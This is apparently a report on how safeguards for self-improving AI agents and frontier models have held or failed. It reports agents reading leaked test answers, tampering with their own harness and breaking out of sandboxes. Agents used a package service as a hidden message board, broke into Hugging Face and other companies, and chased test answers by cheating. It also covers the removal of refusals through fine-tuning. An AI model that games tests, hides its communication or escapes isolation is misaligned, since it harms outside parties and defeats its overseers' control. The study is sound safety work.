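A poor network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the record scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored only 0.364.

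The system had three safeguards against a bad verifier. The kernel ran it on eight cases with known answers, a second agent tried to fool it with 23 invalid solutions, and a third agent checked the final network with a program of its own. All three tested whether the verifier could tell a valid network from an invalid one, but not whether a better network got a higher score. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, but if one had, the system would have treated it as a regression and left it out of the report. The lock held throughout, but its only effect was to keep this scoring mistake in place.

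Somebody therefore has to be able to repair a locked evaluator. Ganesan rewrote the planet-hunting verifier four times. After each repair, scores no longer measure the same thing as they did before. For evaluators that grow over time, Zhou and colleagues recommend rescoring the earlier versions or keeping one set of tasks unchanged for comparison.

### A leaked answer key

Read protection can also fail through an oversight. Roesner and Kohno found that Hyperagents gave its agents a copy of each coding project that left out the hidden tests and model answers but included the version history, which contained both. In some early runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them there and used them. The DGM had the same leak. The Hyperagents developers confirmed the problem and the proposed fix.

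The original coding results may be unaffected, since they came from older models that perhaps never looked in the history. If so, the file permissions were already faulty, but the fault affected results only after someone installed a better model. Developers should therefore retest the locks whenever they upgrade the model inside a self-improving system.

### An audit of the edits

People noticed these faults by chance. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched for similar problems systematically. They had a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, read the published records of five systems and flag suspicious changes.

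The paper defines harness tampering as an edit that makes a version look better without making it more capable, or that breaks a rule, such as one about authorisation, accurate records or complete data. An example is code that stores a different score from the one it measured. The paper sorts each finding by the job the code does (execution, evaluation, selection, recording, or passing material to later versions) and by the kind of rule it breaks.

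| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent | Prominent type of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown | execution (42%) |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | evaluation (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | execution (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | evaluation (38%) |

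ADAS designs new agents and AFlow designs workflows. ScientistOne automates research and changes its workspace, but doesn't rewrite its own harness.

The lock on Hyperagents' evaluator most likely held, and the 59% figure most likely concerns editable code, since the evaluator and task data lay outside the code that the system could edit. The categories describe what a piece of code does, not which component it belongs to, and Hyperagents contains plenty of editable code that evaluates something. For example, its task agents judged research papers, and its meta agent wrote its own tool for tracking scores. Wang and colleagues do not report whether any flagged edit reached a locked component.

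Such edits can still do damage. If the coding agent's private log records a failed repair as a success, the official score stays correct, but later versions will learn from a false history. The findings also don't show that an agent intended to cheat, because the definitions deliberately leave out intention. An edit that drops failed runs from a log counts as tampering even if it is only careless programming.

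The rates are very uncertain. To test the auditor, Wang and colleagues planted pairs of edits in real changes. Both edits in a pair seemed to do the same job in the same place, but only one broke a rule. Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

That second figure applies to single edits, whereas an iteration often contains many. If a change consisted of 15 harmless edits and each independently had a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, it would produce 15 × 0.063, or about 0.95, false findings on average. The chance of at least one would be

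1 − 0.937¹⁵ ≈ 62%.

These numbers are close to the real ones. Hyperagents had 0.94 findings per iteration, and 63.1% of the DGM's iterations had at least one finding. If each iteration had only one edit, the correction would instead raise the Hyperagents rate from 73.6% to (0.736 − 0.063)/(0.749 − 0.063), or about 98%, because the auditor's misses would outnumber its false alarms.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. The planted harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering, so the auditor should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary edits. Wang and colleagues also checked some of the auditor's findings by hand, but the main paper gives error rates only for planted edits. The audit gives good reason to pay attention to questionable edits, but it is poor evidence that three-quarters of Hyperagents' iterations contained tampering.

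Luna was even less accurate at classifying the planted tampering. It identified the right type of code in only 40.2% of cases and the right kind of broken rule in 46.0%, counting missed edits as errors.

Many findings lasted a long time. In Hyperagents and the DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. We would expect this if the evaluator doesn't penalise them, but false findings would persist in the same way, so their survival doesn't make them more credible.

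### Insecure habits from planted tasks

Roesner and Kohno provide firmer evidence that an unwanted change can survive, because they knew what they had planted. Besides the attack on Hyperagents described earlier, they planted tasks for the DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). In SICA, three AI reviewers examine every proposed change.

After two separate runs on the planted tasks, Hyperagents wrote insecure code in all 30 attempts at new, harmless tasks. After runs on clean versions of the same tasks, it wrote insecure code in none of its attempts. The researchers then let an affected agent from each system evolve further on other tasks.

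| Tasks used for further evolution | Hyperagents: insecure answers out of 30 | SICA | DGM with altered instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same planted tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean versions of those tasks | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| A general security benchmark with a relevant task added | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Tasks written to remove this particular fault | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The clean tasks had no effect because their tests didn't check for the protection that the insecure code left out, so the code passed. The general security benchmark also failed to remove the habit. The only tasks that worked were designed by people who already knew what the fault was, and a developer who has just discovered a suspicious agent would rarely know that. Even then, SICA kept a milder version of the bad instruction, and the DGM kept the faulty tool alongside a safe one.

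No locked component failed in any of these experiments. The agents earned their scores without cheating on the tasks they received, and the theorem on hidden gates implies that hiding the gate would not have helped.

The DGM resisted the attack until the researchers rewrote its locked instructions. The original instructions told the system to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, so it had no reason to build the planted fault into a tool. In Hyperagents the corresponding instructions are open-ended, and the system may rewrite them. The two systems are hard to compare because the researchers mostly ran them on different models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided insecure defaults in the DGM even with the altered instructions. Still, the results suggest that the content of a locked instruction matters at least as much as the lock. The DGM's developers wrote the original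 instructions to prevent overfitting, and the security benefit seems to have been accidental.

SICA's three reviewers did not block the insecure instruction. In one run, the meta agent had called it bad security practice and suggested a milder version, but the original remained. The researchers then added a fourth reviewer, told to veto anything insecure. In the first round, this reviewer approved the change anyway, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail the tests, and half the answers to new tasks were insecure. In the next round, it insisted on a safe default, and all the answers were safe. Roesner and Kohno suggest enforcing such a veto mechanically, regardless of the benchmark score.

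The attack works only in some cases. Several other kinds of fault that the researchers tried to plant did not take hold. The experiments were also small, with only five tasks per benchmark and at most two runs for most conditions. A later attempt with a different fault affected 35 of 48 answers from Hyperagents, but only 15 of 48 from SICA. Restricting which people may supply the tasks that a system learns from would have stopped every one of these attacks.

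### The score and the intention behind it

Write protection kept the agents from tampering with their scores. No report on these systems describes an agent altering a locked evaluator, so readers can take Hyperagents' score of 0.710 on the paper task to mean that the agent got 71% of the test cases right. Developers need that assurance to compare versions reliably and notice a decline.

The evidence for this benefit is weaker than it appears. Nobody ran the same system both with the evaluator locked and with it unlocked. Zhang and colleagues ran some preliminary tests with fewer locks, but they unlocked only the choice of parents. The lack of known break-ins is also weak evidence when nobody searched the records for one, as with the Infinity Machine.

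Write-protecting the evaluator did not ensure that high scores matched what the developers wanted. The constants in the adding network, the upside-down scale and the insecure code all scored well, or would have, on evaluators that no agent had changed. In each case the fix was to change the evaluator or the tasks, which is work for people with permission to change locked parts.

None of these experiments can settle whether locks prevent goal drift. Hyperagents and the other systems here change only the code and text around a frozen model, so any shift in their aims would come from files that a developer can read and restore. The experiments therefore cannot test drift caused by changes to the weights, where self-training has already weakened refusals. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well their agents did their tasks, not what goals the agents were pursuing. A proper test would let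 two copies of a system retrain their own weights, one with a locked evaluator and one without, and then give both a task on which the intended goal and the measured one call for different actions.

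## Observed practice: access tiers and misuse by outsiders

Locks that stop a system from changing its own parts exist mostly in research code, but companies already restrict people's access. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that let vetted customers do more with a model than the public can. These programmes cover language models, not complete improvement loops, so they provide evidence about only one component of a self-improving system.

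### Structured access

The argument behind these programmes comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Developers who publish a trained neural network's weights lose control over how people use it. If they instead keep the weights on their own servers, customers can send requests and receive answers without being able to copy or read the weights.

Publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute for controlled access. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its developers worried about offensive answers. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had full use of it. A developer also can't take back information it has published, or stop recipients from passing it on.

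Shevlane divides the necessary restrictions into two groups. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. They can be part of the model, such as trained refusals, or part of the procedure, such as identity checks. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model or building their own version to get around the use controls. Without them, a user who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

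Keeping the model on the developer's servers makes both kinds of control easier. The developer can monitor requests, close an account, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. A harness could be kept there too, so that a customer of the coding agent could submit a bug and receive a repair without seeing the meta agent, the part that was most useful on new tasks in the Hyperagents experiments.

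### The tiers that developers run

Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share an underlying model but have different access tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable is for general use. Its classifiers (programs that screen requests) block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). When they block a request, an older and less capable model answers it. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos, although business customers can also use it indirectly through a product that scans their code for flaws.

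Security work is hard to restrict because, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains, a capability that helps a security team find and fix a flaw can also help someone exploit it. Anthropic therefore blocks most security work in its public models and lifts the blocks in stages for people it has checked.

According to Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want to simulate attacks must confirm that they do background checks, control their own devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. They also need evidence of earlier work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic normally retains their data to watch for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

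The programme also limits what approved companies can pass on to clients. A security firm may use the model on a client's behalf if Anthropic approves the service, but the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model directly.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations access to models trained for security research. OpenAI requires separate approval for the newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, and forbids customers from reselling or sharing access. Customers also need a higher tier to get fewer refusals from more capable general models. Blue is enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red.

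Google also has a security model, which it gave to a small group of testing partners in July 2026, Conger reported in *Autonomous Threat*.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested whether their access tiers make a difference. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each, under the safeguards for each of three access levels. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

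| Level of access | Who can get it | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, no approval | Any customer | 0 of 50 attempts succeeded |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Verified individuals and organisations | 4 of 50 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | 34 of 50 |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, up to 25 users each, reviewed with the US government | 67.6%, the rate without safeguards |
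| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | Any customer | 1.5% of requests completed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | 2.0% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | 95.0% |

The results for Anthropic's first three levels come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The rate without safeguards comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), and the OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Because the two tests are so different, their results can't be used to compare the companies.

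Within each company, the tiers treat the same kind of request differently. However, these figures don't show how often an attacker could succeed by disguising a request, dividing it into harmless-looking pieces or applying under a false identity.

OpenAI's results also show that the model's own refusals were the main safeguard. Daybreak Blue removes the system that screens requests, yet the completion rate rose by only half a percentage point because the model still refused. Several self-improving agents, however, lost the refusals they had learned in training, whereas a screening program that runs outside the improvement loop keeps working when the model changes.

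The upper tiers remove a protection against both misuse by users and the model's own mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse and misalignment. It advises customers to run them in a sandbox away from the open internet and to have any action that needs extra permissions reviewed. When trusted customers get a model with fewer safeguards, safety therefore depends more on limiting what the system itself can do.

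### Misuse, break-ins and imitation

The benefits of giving defenders early access are well documented. Partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first shared Mythos, found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Findings on this scale suggest that the same models could do a great deal of damage if attackers used them, but they don't show how much damage the restrictions have prevented.

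No one has compared tiered access with unrestricted release. That would require two groups of users with the same model, one using it through an access tier and one holding the weights, and a reliable count of the harm each group caused. Even an accurate count of banned accounts would be hard to interpret, because it rises both when misuse increases and when detection improves. OpenAI's statement that it is seeing more attempts at misuse, reported by The Indian Express, is hard to interpret for the same reason.

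Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model with Mythos's hacking abilities. It has since released Fable 5.2 to the public with the blocks described above. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If they are, most of the blocks it removed were false alarms.

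The clearest known failure of an access tier happened within weeks of Mythos's first release. In April 2026, Anthropic began investigating a report that unauthorised users had gained access to the model through an outside contractor's computer systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company had found no sign that the breach extended to its own systems.

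Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a contractor's employee used legitimate access to get into the protected environment. The group guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from data stolen from another company. It then asked Mythos only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice.

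This was a failure of identity checks, because unvetted people used the model. It also exposed a weakness in monitoring, which looks for suspicious requests and can miss an intruder who makes ordinary ones. But the group could only use the model, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it found out. It couldn't have done that if they had copied the weights.

A second intrusion went further into the company but also did not reach the weights. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), from the news site AiSeek, reports that in October 2026 researchers at a firm called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected part of the activity, and that source code, weights and customers' conversations were untouched. This fits the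 idea that a developer should guard its weights separately from its ordinary business systems, though it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had tried to reach the weights and failed.

Any customer can imitate a model through distillation, without breaking in. They send the model a large number of requests and train another model on the answers. The copy may acquire much of the original's skill without its safeguards. Help Net Security and The Indian Express both report that the companies they cover are concerned about distillation, but neither gives a way to estimate how much of any rival model's ability came from it.

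Access tiers probably reduce distillation of the most dangerous skills, because fewer people can collect examples of them. They protect general ability less, because the public version of the same model also displays it. Similarly, if customers of a self-improving system could see every change that the meta agent proposed and whether the gate accepted it, a rival could use those records to train its own meta agent.

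### How much time a restriction buys

Even a perfectly enforced access tier loses much of its value once anyone can download an equally capable model. Researchers estimate how long that takes by finding the earliest closed model that matched an open-weight model's score and counting the months between the two releases.

*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity as of October 2026. The gap is smaller in general ability, where Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.

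Estimates for a single model show that the result depends heavily on the test. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several organisations compared it with earlier closed models.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at about the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| General ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
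| Cybersecurity, CAISI | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, AISI | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

The first row comes from the interactive chart *How far behind is open-source AI?*. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its gaps here are based on the release dates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

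In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in cybersecurity, the opposite of what one would expect from Epoch AI's figures. Hacking ability therefore may not always spread more slowly than other skills. AISI found its longest gap on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the one from short tasks because it used fewer such networks, and they had no active defenders.

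The gap has narrowed. AISI measured it at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and at four to seven months for the two it tested in 2026. Cost is not an obstacle either. At advertised prices, a long run on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek was less capable on that test.

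None of these estimates measures the gap between open-weight models and models that developers have not released. A calculation based on public scores starts counting only when the closed model comes out. If a developer finishes a model in January, gives vetted defenders access in March and releases it to the public in May, and an open-weight model matches it in August, the calculation gives a gap of three months, although the developer finished its model seven months before the match.

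- The published gap is three months, from May to August.
- The defenders had five months to find and repair flaws.
- The developer's own staff were ahead of the open-weight model for seven months.

In August 2026 OpenAI postponed the release of Astra after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A month earlier the company was testing an unnamed model more powerful than GPT-5.6 Sol, its latest product, according to Conger. The strongest self-improving systems may run on models like these, which a developer keeps for its own use.

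The most relevant period for preventing misuse is between when defenders first get access to a model and when an open-weight equivalent becomes available. The months when only the developer has the model don't make a hospital's software safer unless the developer uses that time to find flaws in that software.

The defenders' head start is useful only if repairs reach users in time. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. An attacker with such a model doesn't have to discover a flaw, since the repair shows where it is. A restricted model that finds thousands of flaws could therefore create opportunities for people with weaker models if software makers distribute updates slowly.

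Past gaps also do not reliably predict future ones. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. For a self-improving system, an outsider would need a suitable harness as well as a model, and Hyperagents did not work with the open-weight models that Roesner and Kohno tried. The need for a working harness may add to the delay, but nobody has measured by how much.

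### Fine-tuning by customers

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The customer uploads the examples, the developer's servers train a separate version of the model, and the customer uses that version through the same service. The customer still can't read the weights but can make limited changes to a copy of them. Fine-tuning can therefore lead to deliberate misuse and unintended changes in behaviour.

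A bank, for instance, might fine-tune the coding agent's model on a thousand of its own repairs without meaning to weaken any safeguard. The model's safety could still decay, as it did in the self-trained coding models that almost stopped refusing malware requests. The developer would therefore have to test the new version as well as screen the training data.

A malicious customer can try to undermine a model's safety training through fine-tuning. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten specially written examples did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and cost less than $0.20. That model is now very old, and the result doesn't show how well developers currently screen such data. Gomes also cites a 2025 finding by AISI that safeguards could be removed from models with downloadable weights in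 a few minutes, using a few dozen examples, despite techniques meant to prevent it.

More recently, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber from its own GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to reduce refusals, and the completion rate for advanced security requests rose from 2.0% to 95.0%. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, and OpenAI had full access to the weights, which a customer would not have. Still, the result shows that further training can remove almost all of a current model's refusals in one area.

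These results do not show what goals the altered models pursue. If a person intends the resulting harm, it is misuse, whether or not the models' goals have changed.

A developer that keeps the weights can limit damage by inspecting the training examples, repeating its safety tests on each new version, screening requests with a separate program that the training cannot affect, and deleting a version if something goes wrong. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access, so a developer gives them up when it publishes weights. It is then left mainly with refusal training, which is often easy to reverse.

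Many attackers wouldn't need to reverse a model's safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's security tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help agents develop exploits, although the model seemed to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models.

Fine-tuning by customers is safer if each customer's version stays separate. If the coding agent learned from every customer's examples and installed the result for everyone, one malicious customer could alter the version everyone else uses. The planted tasks spread an insecure habit this way in Hyperagents. A developer that offers both fine-tuning and self-improvement should therefore keep customers' versions out of the archive from which the meta agent builds new ones.

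### The case for open weights

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make AI less safe, because restrictions without a supervised alternative move risk to places where nobody can see it.

The argument starts from the unequal distribution of computing power. According to figures cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Most countries can't train a leading model. If they also can't download one, they have to send their data to foreign companies, whose terms and governments they don't control. With downloaded weights, a ministry or hospital can run a smaller model on its own machines and adapt it to local needs.

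Gomes expects some people who can't get approved access to use unapproved tools in secret, and others to turn to providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. Either way, their activity moves from services that someone can audit to ones that nobody audits. He compares open weights with strong encryption, which the United States failed to keep from spreading in the 1990s because anybody could copy the code.

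Third, he argues that restricting downloads does not fix the underlying weakness. Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from a closed model as well as an open one, so the problem is not limited to models with downloadable weights. European rules place obligations on people who substantially modify a model, but removing safeguards takes too little compute to reach the threshold.

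Gomes proposes regulating hardware instead. Chips could keep signed records of large training runs, restrict the most capable models to approved machines, and lose some functions if they failed to check in regularly. An international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would oversee the system, so that no single company or government decided who could use AI.

Recent events support several parts of this case. Project Glasswing had no Indian members at first, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). India's software industry association reportedly objected that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable 5, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. A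 foreign hospital that depended on either model could have done nothing about that decision.

Restrictions also obstruct the people they are supposed to help. Axios reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

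In the same article, Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A criminal group can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't replace its software that quickly. On this view, even a few months in which only defenders have a capability are quite valuable.

Gomes's evidence that restrictions displace risk is also weaker than the rest of his argument. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using public AI tools against their employer's rules, but the survey doesn't show that limited access to weights was the reason. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips. That is a problem for his own proposal, because smugglers could supply unregulated hardware too. Chips already in use would lack the new controls for years, as he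 acknowledges, and many open-weight models run on ordinary computers.

Open and closed models are both vulnerable to fine-tuning, but the company running a closed model can refuse a suspicious set of training examples or delete the resulting model, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially for models with extreme capabilities, and he doesn't claim that open-weight models are safe in themselves. The remaining disagreement is about two numbers that nobody has: how many of the people excluded by a tier switch to an open-weight model, and how much harm they do with it compared with the harm the tier prevents.

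Without those numbers, caution makes sense for the most dangerous capabilities, because a developer that restricts access too much can widen it later but cannot recall weights it has published. Anthropic extended its programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, and in November 2026 a software company in Jaipur announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2, as The Tech Portal reports. Makers of open-weight models face the same choice. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work.

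## Incident reports: how sandboxes and network isolation have held

OpenAI's advice to run its less restricted models in a sandbox assumes that the sandbox will contain them. In July 2026, the company's own sandboxes failed to contain models it was testing. Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AISI also disclosed that year that models had attacked real targets during testing. These cases are evidence about limits on what a system itself can reach, not about misuse, because nobody intended the harm.

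### What each form of isolation closes

The simplest sandboxes run on the same machine as other programs. A container, the most common type, gives a program its own files but shares an operating system with the other programs. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so a program that takes control of that system still has to get through the software that imitates the hardware to reach the rest of the machine. Either could keep the coding agent away from payroll files on the same computer.

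Neither blocks network access unless the developer does so separately, and neither hides everything about its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified its host by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

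A sandbox without network access, like the one around Hyperagents, blocks direct connections to outside computers. A language-model agent's sandbox usually still needs a connection to the developer's servers, because the model's weights stay there while the sandbox carries out the actions the model requests. The rules for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allow only this connection by default. Coding work often needs another, to an internal service that supplies software libraries. Because the weights are outside the sandbox, a system that retrains itself also needs isolation around the training machines.

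An air gap removes every network connection to the outside, so the weights, harness and sandbox must all be on the same side of it. People still carry data in and out, and each channel they use can also carry something harmful, as the table shows for the coding agent.

| Channel | Why the coding agent needs it | What could cross |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Bug reports, code and feedback | Planted tasks that teach an insecure habit |
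| Outputs | Finished repairs | A repair with a hidden fault, which staff then install on live systems |
| Updates | New libraries, or a newer model | Infected software, or a model too capable for the existing locks |
| Maintenance | Backups, logs and replacement parts | Data on a technician's laptop, or a temporary connection that stays open |
| Staff | Decisions about doubtful changes | A convincing but false explanation of why a change is safe |

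A developer can narrow all of these channels but can't close the first two if the system has to learn from its work. Suppose a courier brings the isolated coding agent fifty bug reports a week and takes away fifty repairs. The agent needs at least a yes or no for each repair to learn whether it worked in the company's software. Without those answers, it can practise only on stored problems. This may be enough for mathematics, or for self-invented coding problems that an interpreter can check, and a developer could load the data once and seal the machine. But the sealed agent would learn nothing about later changes to software libraries.

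In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) argued that AI containers should protect against information leaks and the manipulation of people, as well as cyberattacks from inside. Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, which does not rely on a perfect container. They would train the model to have good aims, and use access control and monitoring to limit the harm if that training fails.

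### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI's system had the narrowest opening. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the company's sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal package service that could reach the internet to fetch packages.

The first signs of trouble appeared during training in May, two months before the main incident. An agent needed a file that it couldn't reach from its sandbox, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Agents in separate runs found such notes and began to use the service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, they didn't have to break in, because the company had given them shared credentials for the service. By the end of the month, some agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

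Staff found the message board after a security alert in June, but those on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board, using folder names.

On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked its first attempt to reach the internet, but it got past them through Artifactory. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

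The agents were looking for answers to a hacking test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already found the right answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read, in public material about the test, that the grader also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra intrusions could not have raised their scores. Blocking access to the grader had not stopped the agents from acting on a wrong guess about how it worked.

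OpenAI responded by removing Artifactory from this research environment, running every workload there in a small virtual machine, and at first blocking all outgoing connections. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the activity (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's ordinary safeguards might have helped earlier. In a later test, running a model with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

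### One open connection, several companies

Most of the other cases began with a simpler failure. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, ran hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. Anthropic admits in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that neither company knew about the error, and that checking the connections beforehand could have revealed it.

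Anthropic added a fourth incident in September, when it published a fuller assessment. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar case in August, and Google's became public in September. OpenAI also disclosed one from the same source, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*.

The account of the harm in Meta's case comes from an unnamed source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. The details of Google's case come from Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026).

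| Model | Harm | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third parties' systems | Had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data and deleted records at one company | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
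| Anthropic's internal research model | Compromised one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Changed another company's internal systems | Exploited a security flaw |
| Google's Gemini | Entered the systems of three companies; Google says it did no damage | Stopped in each case, according to Google |

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought the models had also read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

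It reached this view partly by restarting the models from points in the original records and changing what they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

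Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. The open connection made the harm possible, and the models' behavior determined its extent. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

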